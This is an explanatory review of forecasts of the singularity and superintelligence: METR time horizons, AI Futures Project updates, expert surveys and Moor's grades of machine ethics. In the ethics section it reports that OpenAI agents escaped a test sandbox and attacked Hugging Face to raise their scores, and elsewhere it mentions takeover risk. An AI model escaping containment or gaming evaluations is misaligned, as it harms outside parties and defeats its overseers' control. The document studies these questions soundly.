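# Forecasts of the singularity and of machine ethics, and the "rapture of the nerds" critique

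## What the forecasts are about

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology, driven by machines smarter than people, changes too fast for people to predict or control. Most accounts start from superintelligence, a system that far surpasses the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Researchers, forecasters and the heads of AI companies have predicted when both will arrive, and in November 2026 some of those predictions became much earlier. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported for the defence news site Defense One that experts now think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. Some people who expect such a machine also expect it to work out its own moral views.

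### Where the idea came from

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) wrote *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of his friend, who had worked on the theory of computing late in life. In it he recalled a conversation with von Neumann about technology and ways of living that were changing ever faster, so that history seemed to approach "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. The word comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a graphed equation veers off towards infinity and stops giving useful results (SF Encyclopedia, *Singularity*). Ulam paraphrases the conversation without dating it, and his sentence doesn't mention intelligent machines.

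The British mathematician I. J. Good brought machines into the forecasts with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an "ultraintelligent machine", which Good defined as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

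The early steps of this argument follow from Good's definition, but the explosion does not, because it also depends on how much better each machine is than the last and how long the next one takes to build, which the definition doesn't specify.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, brought the word "singularity" and the argument for it together in a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, progress will go much faster and will include the creation of still more intelligent entities on a still shorter time scale. Animals often adapt to problems no faster than natural selection works, whereas people can run through possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such simulations at far higher speeds would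 have roughly the same advantage over people as people have over animals. Vinge called the event a singularity because existing models of the world would fail there. He insisted that superhuman intelligence was its essence, and thought that without it there would only be a glut of technical riches. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He also thought I. J. Good had stopped short of the most disturbing consequence, which was that a machine more intelligent than people would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

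Artificial intelligence was one of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence. The other three were that large computer networks might "wake up" together with their users, that people might become superhumanly intelligent through close links with computers, and that biologists might improve the human brain directly. He thought amplifying human intelligence was very likely easier than building artificial intelligence from scratch.

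The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the merging of people and machines central to his forecast. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) expected nonbiological intelligence to match human intelligence within a quarter of a century and then far exceed it, while tiny robots in the body and brain greatly enhanced people's own intelligence. The first chapter defines the singularity as a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. In a passage from a later book, quoted by the blogger Daniel S. Smith, Kurzweil describes minds freed from the skull and expanded millions-fold, and calls this the core of his definition. Kurzweil differs from Good in expecting people to become more intelligent along with the machines rather than be left behind. His date for the singularity is therefore partly a forecast about brain interfaces and medicine, as well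 as AI.

### Three events and their dates

News stories often treat three events as one, though they need not happen at the same time. Human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), can do any intellectual task as well as a human. Superintelligence goes far beyond that. Both are levels of ability, which somebody could in principle test. The singularity is a period of change in the world, and it might begin long after the machines exist if experiments, factories or laws delayed their effects. It might even come without advanced AI, by Vinge's biological route.

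Kurzweil keeps the three apart. He expects human-level AI by 2029, superintelligence in the years after it, and the singularity only in 2045.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, instead places the singularity before AI that outdoes people at everything. In July 2026 he said on a podcast that the singularity had already begun. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) and many other outlets reported the remark. A year earlier, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity*, he had predicted that AI would exceed human intelligence across the board by 2030. Khaleej Times' *What is the AI singularity?* (2026) warned readers not to take the podcast remark as confirmation that OpenAI had achieved AGI, or human-level AI.

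Whether Altman contradicts himself depends on how the singularity is defined. IBTimes UK defines it as the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and begins improving itself faster than people can predict or control. By that definition, the singularity cannot have arrived if AI has yet to surpass people. Khaleej Times describes it as the point at which AI-driven progress accelerates beyond people's ability to predict or control it. That requires no particular level of intelligence, so Altman's statements are consistent under this looser definition. But his claim is then hard to check, because he sees an exponential curve with no single tipping point, as The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism* reported. The same article reports that he announced "an era of superintelligence", but it also quotes his June 2025 essay, which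 said humanity was only "close to building" superintelligence.

Forecasters who want their predictions checked use narrower milestones. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, predicts when two of them will be reached. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, which exists when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The second is "top-expert-dominating AI", which is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote on 10 November that the first would likely arrive in 2027 and gave the second a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

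Writers use "superintelligence" inconsistently, so "superintelligence in 2027" can be a forecast about AI research (the first milestone) or about all expert work (the second). Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, applies the word only to the second. He points out that people who expect a long wait usually dispute the step from the first to the second, because an AI that excels at AI research might still need data from other fields that take time to collect. He finds some bottleneck of this kind plausible but admits that he has not thought it through. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, uses the word for either milestone but warns that different people are talking about different things.

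### What a median forecast means

Most of these dates come with a probability. A forecaster who is unsure when an event will happen spreads her probability over the coming years, including some for "never". Her median forecast is the year by which she thinks the event has a 50% chance of having happened. A group's median forecast is the middle date among its members' forecasts, with half earlier and half later.

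Journalists regularly report a 50% chance by a given year as a prediction for that year. Vive USA's *¿Cuándo la IA superará a los humanos?*, a Spanish-language story of November 2026, describes an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, who gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to outperform people at every task by 2047. The headline advertised the year in which AI "will take control", but the reporter concedes further down that the survey contains no such prediction. A 50% chance by 2047 means that arrival by then is as likely as arrival later or not at all. The chance of arrival in 2047 itself may be only a percent or two.

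In the same survey, the researchers gave full automation of all human occupations a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. The probability rises by about half a percentage point a year on average between those dates, and the remaining 50% lies beyond 2116, so it would be odd to report this as a prediction that the last job will disappear in 2116. The median is also 69 years later than the one for the other question, though the two questions sound much alike, so a survey date means little without the wording of the question.

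Someone who gives the second milestone in Lifland and colleagues' forecast a 65% chance of arriving before 2028 has a median date before 2028, while someone who gives it 35% has a later one, because the median is the date by which the probability reaches 50%. A reporter could fairly say that the first person expects such AI by the end of 2027 and the second does not, though both take the possibility very seriously. The group's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much. If governments or companies did, and 2027 passed without such a researcher, the forecast would not have failed.

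### An ethics of its own

People who discuss whether a machine could have "an ethics of its own" may mean any of three things. In principle, a machine could fit one of these meanings but not the others.

In the weakest sense, the machine has values that nobody chose. Its developers train it towards one thing and it comes to pursue another. A possible example dates from July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) got out of a supposedly isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. According to the forecasting newsletter Telling the Future, they were trying to get better test scores. Observers can see only the agents' behaviour, which doesn't show whether they had acquired a lasting preference for high scores or were pursuing the task in front of them by a route their developers had failed to block.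 Only the preference would be a value of their own, and even that would hardly count as ethics.

On a more demanding reading, the machine reasons its way to moral conclusions that people had not reached. Vinge suggests a possible example. He wrote that the familiar frame of good and evil assumes separate, unchanging minds with only slow links between them. Minds that can copy themselves, merge and exchange thoughts at high speed would have to decide where one self ends and another begins, and he wondered whether the rule might depend on the bandwidth of the connection. A machine that worked out such a rule and could defend it would have an ethics of its own in this sense. A machine that proposed the "Meta-Golden Rule", that people should treat their inferiors as they would want their superiors to treat them, would only be repeating a human idea. Vinge mentions this rule too, and credits it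 to Good from memory, having failed to find the source.

In the strongest sense the machine is a full moral agent, which makes moral judgements and holds itself to them. The usual vocabulary for this comes from the philosopher James Moor. Moor (2006), in *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics*, sorts machines into four grades:

- An ethical-impact agent is a machine whose use has moral consequences, such as software that affects people's privacy.
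- An implicit ethical agent has safety and reliability built into its design, as a cash machine or an autopilot does. It need not represent any moral principle.
- An explicit ethical agent represents moral principles and reasons from them to a judgement about the case at hand.
- A full ethical agent resembles a human moral decision-maker in most of the respects that matter. It can judge a wide variety of situations and can often justify its judgements.

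In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, an essay for general readers in Philosophy Now, Moor adds that one machine can belong to several grades. He also allows that a machine might acquire ethical insights through neural network training or simulated evolution, without a programmer writing the rules.

Only the full ethical agent fits the strongest sense. A care robot would be a candidate if it concluded that a family's instruction would wrong the patient, gave its reasons, and refused, even though obeying would have earned it a better rating. But an explicit agent might compute the same refusal from principles its makers had supplied, and a bystander who saw only the refusal could not tell which kind of agent the robot was.

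### Where the views part

Critics mockingly call the singularity "the rapture of the nerds", after the Christian belief that the faithful will rise bodily to heaven. They argue that the forecast dates express a religious hope in technical terms, with a transformed life and an escape from death on a day that is always expected soon.

Part of that charge concerns the record of past forecasts. Vinge knew of the complaint in 1993. An acquaintance, Charles Platt, had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, and Vinge named specific years to avoid being accused of the same vagueness. The accuracy of forecasts like his is evidence of how far to trust the new ones. Even an accurate record would not settle the question, because the forecasts with the nearest dates depend on Good's argument, and people disagree about whether AI can speed up its own development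 and whether a gain in AI research would carry over to everything else experts do.

People who agree on every forecast date can still disagree about ethics. Some expect a more intelligent machine to reach better moral views because it is more intelligent. Others hold that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A further question is when a machine might have an ethics of its own, in any of the three senses, and what would count as evidence that it did.

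## The case that superintelligence is near

Most forecasts that superintelligence is near are extrapolations. The forecaster finds a quantity that has grown at a steady rate, decides what level would amount to human-level or superhuman AI, and works out when the trend will reach that level. Kurzweil used the computing power that a dollar buys. Since 2025 forecasters have relied more on the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, and lately on the pace of research at AI companies.

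### Computing power per dollar

Kurzweil starts from his "law of accelerating returns". He holds that evolutionary processes, in which he includes technology, speed up exponentially because each stage supplies the tools for the next. For instance, engineers design new chips on computers that run on the previous generation. A successful technology also attracts more investment, so the growth rate itself can rise. In his 2005 book, he found the same pattern in computer memory, DNA sequencing, internet traffic and nanotechnology patents.

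Critics replied that exponential growth never lasts. Someone who extrapolated from the moon landing of 1969 would have expected large lunar bases by now. Kurzweil agrees that no single technology grows exponentially forever. In his view, each grows slowly, then quickly, and then levels off in an S-curve. But he argues that as one technology levels off, engineers look harder for a replacement, and a chain of S-curves can add up to one long exponential. Transistors, for example, took over when vacuum tubes stopped getting faster. Kurzweil counted four kinds of computing hardware before the integrated circuit and expected another, probably based on carbon nanotubes, to follow it. The forecaster Theodore Modis thinks the whole chain will level off too. At the point where Kurzweil expects growth to explode, Modis expects only another hundredfold increase. It is hard to tell from the data who is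 right, because an exponential and an S-curve look much the same until the S-curve begins to level off.

Kurzweil estimated that the human brain performs 10¹⁶ (ten thousand trillion) calculations per second, and he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by around 2020. He acknowledged that hardware alone would not be intelligent and that researchers would also have to learn how the brain works. He expected increasingly sharp brain scans to give them an effective model of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. Computers would then pass the Turing test by 2029, he predicted, meaning that a judge holding a written conversation could not tell the machine from a person. He chose 2045 for the singularity because he expected machine intelligence to be a billion times more powerful by then than all human brains combined.

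The hardware part of this forecast is not very sensitive to errors in the estimate of computing power needed. Kurzweil thought that copying a particular person's brain might take 10¹⁹ calculations per second, a thousand times his figure for human intelligence in general. A thousandfold increase is ten doublings, so if computing power per dollar doubled every year, an error of that size would delay the hardware by only ten years. The software part has no such margin for error. The neuroscientist David Linden objected that data about the brain might be growing exponentially while insight into it grew only linearly. In that case, the model of human intelligence could be very late even if computing power were plentiful.

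Kurzweil's 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, keeps his forecast dates of 2029 and 2045. By then AI had taken a different route from the one he described in 2005, with systems built by training large neural networks on enormous amounts of text and with little help from brain scans. A sympathetic reader can count it in Kurzweil's favour that neural networks, whose basic idea was decades old, worked well only once computing was cheap enough. Still, the 2029 date now needs a different argument from his original one.

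### The length of tasks AI can complete

Computing power is an input, and forecasters prefer to extrapolate what the machines can do. The measure they use most is the time horizon, published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person would need. METR times skilled people on a large set of software engineering and research tasks, or estimates how long they would take. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits an S-shaped curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

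A two-hour horizon means that the model succeeds at about half of the tasks of this kind that take people two hours. It doesn't mean that the model works for two hours, or that it can do everything a person can do in that time.

In January 2026 METR released version 1.1 of its estimates, based on 228 tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, had a horizon of about three and a half minutes. GPT-5, from 2025, reached 3 hours 34 minutes, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached 5 hours 20 minutes, with a confidence interval from under three hours to over twelve. METR estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019. It got 131 days when it counted only from 2023, and 89 days when it counted only from 2024.

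Which of these rates to extrapolate depends on why progress sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves to METR's horizons and three other measures, then tested how well each curve predicted results left out of the fit. One of the eight was a hyperbola, which reaches a mathematical singularity at a finite date. On three of the measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines (on a logarithmic scale for METR's horizons), one for older models and another, two to three times as steep, for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. But several other accelerating curves fitted nearly as well on each of these measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. The fourth measure, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

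There is good evidence that progress sped up in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, but much weaker evidence that it will keep speeding up. A forecaster who expects the faster pace to last will use a doubling time of about four months, while one who thinks it was a temporary boost might go back to seven months.

In May 2026 METR also warned that time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable on its task set. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. Once a model succeeds at nearly every task, its horizon depends on a few of these long ones. Shorter horizons also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR moved to this set, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The change of tasks was the main reason the estimated doubling time since 2024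 fell from 109 days to 89.

The extrapolation itself is simple:

months needed = doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ present horizon)

Suppose a model has a horizon of 16 hours and the target is a working month of 167 hours. The target is 10.4 times longer, or about 3.4 doublings away. If the horizon doubles every four months, models would reach the target in about 13.5 months. If it doubles every seven months, they would take about 24. The starting point matters less than the growth rate, as it did in Kurzweil's calculation. If the true horizon were only eight hours, reaching the target would take just one more doubling.

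METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, in an update published on 20 November by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Citing the technology news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon would reach a working month after about two more doublings, which would take about seven and a half months at that pace.

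These calculations assume that the doubling time stays constant, that succeeding half the time is good enough, and that METR's tasks resemble the work people want done. The last assumption is probably the weakest. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer than METR's on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, but two or three times shorter on randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies. If horizons were always two or three times shorter, a four-month doubling time would mean a delay of only four to six months in the forecast.

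Redwood Research saw no sign that the gap between METR's tasks and internal ones was growing quickly. But the writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap widens every month, citing data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI. He writes that, at an 80% success rate, the horizon on OpenAI's real tasks grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. If he is right, the forecast uses the wrong growth rate, and its error increases the further ahead it extends.

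METR's own update partly supports him. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two tests of judgement. METR asked AI models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. It also asked models to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. AI companies train models heavily on coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Training a model to choose a good research direction is harder, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

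### Models of automated research

A model with a month-long horizon would still not be a superintelligence. For the remaining progress, the forecasts with the earliest dates rely on Good's argument that machines able to do AI research would speed up the development of their successors.

The best-known version of this case is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). Daniel Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI before he helped set up the AI Futures Project. The team wrote the story period by period, starting with the months up to mid-2025 and asking each time what would happen next. When they reached an ending, they discarded the draft and started again. In the published version, AI automates coding in 2027 and then takes over more and more of its own development. The story then splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending, and superintelligence arrives only in these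 endings.

The year in the title, 2027, was the single year the authors thought most likely, though readers often took it as their median forecast. Their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster who allows for a long delay can give 2027 a higher probability than any other year and still think the forecast event will probably not happen by the end of it.

The group has since moved its dates in both directions. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported a new date of 2034 for superintelligence and quoted Kokotajlo's own forecast of "around 2030".

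Forecast dates began to move earlier again in the spring. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) forecast the arrival of an "automated coder", which exists when an AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. New models had kept to METR's fast trend, and he shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. At a doubling time of four months, that change alone moves the forecast about half a year earlier.

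By August the forecasters were unhappy with this method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or even whether any finite horizon does. They preferred to extrapolate "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they tracked doublings of uplift minus 1. Engineers who go from 1.2 times as fast to 1.4 times as fast have doubled their gain from AI. The new method changed little, and the group's dates became only slightly earlier.

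Less than three months later they moved much further. The largest reason was METR's estimate, published on 5 November, that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace, mostly thanks to AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR called the figure very uncertain. Lifland and colleagues inferred from the estimate that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, which put the real world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

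They then dated the superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | What it extrapolates | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent pace of progress, in a straight line, until AI is good enough at judging which research is worth doing | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | The growth in how much people say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's graph of how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
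| Uplift per point of ability | The growing speed-up that comes with each extra point on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | AI improving its own software, which he expects to give superintelligence in about a year if the process sustains itself | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Only those simulated futures in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026 | February 2027 |

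The best argument for the group's conclusion is that most of these methods don't depend on an intelligence explosion. The extrapolations of research taste, labour uplift and automation levels leave out any further speed-up from automation but still give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Someone who doubts Good's argument could therefore accept the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and disagree with the forecasters only about what happens next.

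However, the six methods are not fully independent. Research taste, uplift per point and the filtered model all rely on METR's estimate of the recent jump in the pace of progress, so all three would give later dates if that estimate were too high. The labour-uplift method avoids that problem but relies on people's own accounts of how much AI helps them, which the forecasters suspect are too optimistic.

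The February 2027 date needs the most caution. The forecasters' model had nearly ruled out what they now believed had happened, but they kept it and selected the few simulated futures that matched. They investigated why the model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the simulations to match a smaller speed-up in May 2026, the dates moved later. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent. They warned that the modelling might contain errors, but thought it very unlikely that any would undermine the main conclusions.

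The group combined these results with its members' own judgement in its November forecast, which predicted a superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027 and gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029, so his date moved earlier by a year or more. Eli Lifland's moved further, from a median of about 2030 to 2027, according to a post of his that Mowshowitz quotes.

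All these dates are conditional on there being no deliberate slowdown. But the group hopes for one, and called for the whole industry to pause until governments could reach an international agreement.

### What forecasters and company heads said in autumn 2026

Paul Christiano reached a similar view in a different way. He heads the Alignment Research Center, which works on keeping AI systems under human control, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he speaks only for himself. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down. That is near the bottom of the AI Futures Project's range for a similar period.

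His main precedent is mathematics. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he told an audience in Toronto that AI had produced more mathematical advances in October than in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if the same occurred in machine learning. He thinks machine learning resembles mathematics in many ways, and that the companies are putting far more money and attention into automating machine learning. But he also called it "messier" and said computing power limits it more. That difference is large, because a mathematician can often check a proof without running anything, while an AI researcher may need weeks of expensive computing to find out whether an idea works. He said the current pace cannot last forever, but saw no evidence that it would slow in the next four years.

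The lectures *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) describe a high risk that AI systems will take over from humans within three years. They add that no quantitative model or set of past cases could provide a number for that risk, so any figure is a subjective opinion.

Mowshowitz thinks the AI Futures Project has gone slightly too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks it is clearly a mistake to dismiss the possibility of superintelligence in 2027, but he worries that some people now expect it. He also criticized the sudden change of dates. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their own acceleration for months, he argued, and people should have moved their forecasts then. Outsiders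 had some reason to wait for METR, because both companies profit when investors believe they are close to superintelligence, although METR also had to rely on Anthropic's data.

Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagreed more widely in a conversation that Patel published on 27 November as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Kokotajlo said that full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not in 2027, and that progress would then probably accelerate a great deal. He expects AI's present weaknesses, such as needing far more data than a person does, to disappear fairly quickly after that. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040.

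Erdil and Kokotajlo differ mainly over whether AI could keep improving itself through better software alone, without many more chips or much new real-world data. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance in the next three years, and Kokotajlo more than 50%. Their views of the present are much closer than their forecast dates suggest. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Both thought even Erdil's lower odds were high enough to require a serious plan.

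Patel takes a position between theirs. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he said he expects superintelligence by 2030. He had not always expected it so soon, and had spent the previous year and a half arguing that AI models lack basic abilities to learn and that this makes them less useful at work.

The heads of the AI companies have generally been vaguer. By April 2025, as Kokotajlo and colleagues noted, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted human-level AI within five years, or by about 2030. In autumn 2026 Google's leaders talked about self-improvement but named no year for superintelligence. The Random Archivist's blog post *2027* quotes Google's co-founder Sergey Brin as saying on 14 October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill" (RSI is recursive self-improvement). He meant that researchers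 and models were working together on the next models, with people still very much involved. Two weeks later Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI was already speeding up the training and release of models, and that he expected more acceleration over the next twelve months.

Anthropic has made the most specific prediction, that "powerful AI" will arrive by early 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses the term for a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can carry out long projects by itself. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credited the company for making a prediction at all, but called for a more precise one with milestones that people could check along the way. It also judged the prediction unlikely to come true.

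## What surveys and forecasting panels say

The forecasters who expect superintelligence in 2027 are a small group, and many of them study AI forecasts full-time or work at AI companies. Surveys have reached thousands of other researchers, who usually give later dates. In most of the larger surveys since 2012, respondents gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by a year between 2040 and about 2060. But these dates depend heavily on who the organisers asked and how they worded the question. Almost all of the answers predate autumn 2026.

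### How a survey produces a date

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports on the October 2023 round. The team looked for everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading conferences or in one leading journal, and found working email addresses for 18,459 people. They offered each a $50 reward, and 2,778 (15%) responded.

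That rate is ordinary for a survey of this size, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a rival survey that more than 4,000 researchers answered, but AI Impacts puts its response rate at 4%. AI Impacts is not a neutral judge of a rival, and the response rate matters less than whether the people who answered think differently from those who didn't. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* charged that the 2023 survey leaned towards alarm. AI Impacts says in its defence that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. It adds that respondents who had barely thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median chance of human extinction or a similar disaster, 5%, as everyone else.

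This is a good answer about risk, but it leaves open whether the dates are biased. The known bias probably made the survey's date slightly later, not earlier, than a representative sample would have given. People who took their first degree in Asia were somewhat less likely to respond, and those who did respond expected human-level AI 11 years earlier than the other respondents.

The survey's main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, consider what would be feasible rather than what companies would adopt, and ignore tasks in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. This standard is more demanding than the usual sense of human-level AI, because it covers cost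 as well as ability and isn't limited to intellectual tasks.

Grace and colleagues did not ask for a single date. Half the respondents gave the number of years until they would put the chance at 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance that such machines would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. Each person therefore supplied three points, and the researchers fitted a smooth curve through them (a cumulative gamma distribution, which starts at zero and climbs towards 100%). The curve gives an estimate of that person's probability for every year in between. The group's forecast is the average of all the individual curves:

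F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] ÷ n

Here F₁(t) is the first respondent's probability that the machines will be feasible by year t, and n is the number of respondents. The headline date is the year when F reaches 50%.

The survey averaged 1,714 forecast curves, which gave a 10% chance of the machines by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. An average like this can hide disagreement. If one respondent gave a 90% chance by 2040 and another gave 10%, the average would be 50% and the group's date would be 2040, although one expects the machines well before then and the other well after. A larger sample would make the average more precise, but it would not make the respondents agree or give anyone more knowledge of the future.

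Whether the question fixed probabilities or years had a surprisingly large effect on the forecasts. People given fixed probabilities reached 50% after 17 years, in 2040, while those given fixed years reached it after 34, in 2057. AI Impacts had seen the same pattern in earlier rounds. It doesn't know which format is more accurate, so it weights them equally.

### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

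Grace and colleagues asked 774 respondents when "full automation of labor" would be feasible, meaning that for any occupation, someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2116, 69 years later than the equivalent date for tasks.

These answers are very hard to reconcile. An occupation is a collection of tasks, or one complicated task, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every job. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so a difference between the respondents can't explain the gap. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

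Grace and colleagues do not know the cause but suggest several possibilities. Only the task question included an instruction to assume that science would continue undisturbed, so respondents who expected a war or other disaster might have given a later date for occupations. That expectation would have to be very common to explain the 69-year gap. Some respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Others may have imagined companies replacing their staff, despite instructions not to.

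The order of the questions could matter more. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to become automatable. (The most popular answers were jobs in computing and mathematics.) No similar questions came before the task question. If thinking about the hardest job pushes the date back, the occupation answers may be more considered, and 2047 may be too early. But a vivid example of a difficult job can also make people forget how much technology may change in several decades.

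So the one survey supports at least four dates:

| What respondents considered | Year of a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| Every task, starting from probabilities | 2040 |
| Every task, starting from years | 2057 |
| Every task, both formats combined | 2047 |
| Every occupation, both formats combined | 2116 |

News stories generally used 2047, which is defensible but leaves out the answers to a nearly identical question. *2022 AI expert survey results*, AI Impacts' first announcement of the findings from its previous round, had already described leaving out the occupation data as a bias in that round's headline date.

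Respondents gave machines a 50% chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years, by 2050. That is three years after the date they gave for machines outdoing people at everything. The two answers don't strictly contradict each other, since human mathematicians rarely solve such problems either, but they suggest that respondents did not base their dates on a single picture of the future.

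### How the dates have moved

If wording matters this much, it is safest to compare surveys that used the same words. The best-known early survey, which the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013, used different words, so it isn't directly comparable. They sent a short questionnaire to four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek association for AI, and the 100 most-cited authors in AI. Of the 549 people contacted, 170 answered. Their median estimates were a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

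Müller and Bostrom used the same term as AI Impacts but set a lower standard, a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. AI Impacts' first survey, in 2016, found a later date of 2061, but it asked about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The later date therefore does not necessarily mean that researchers had become more doubtful.

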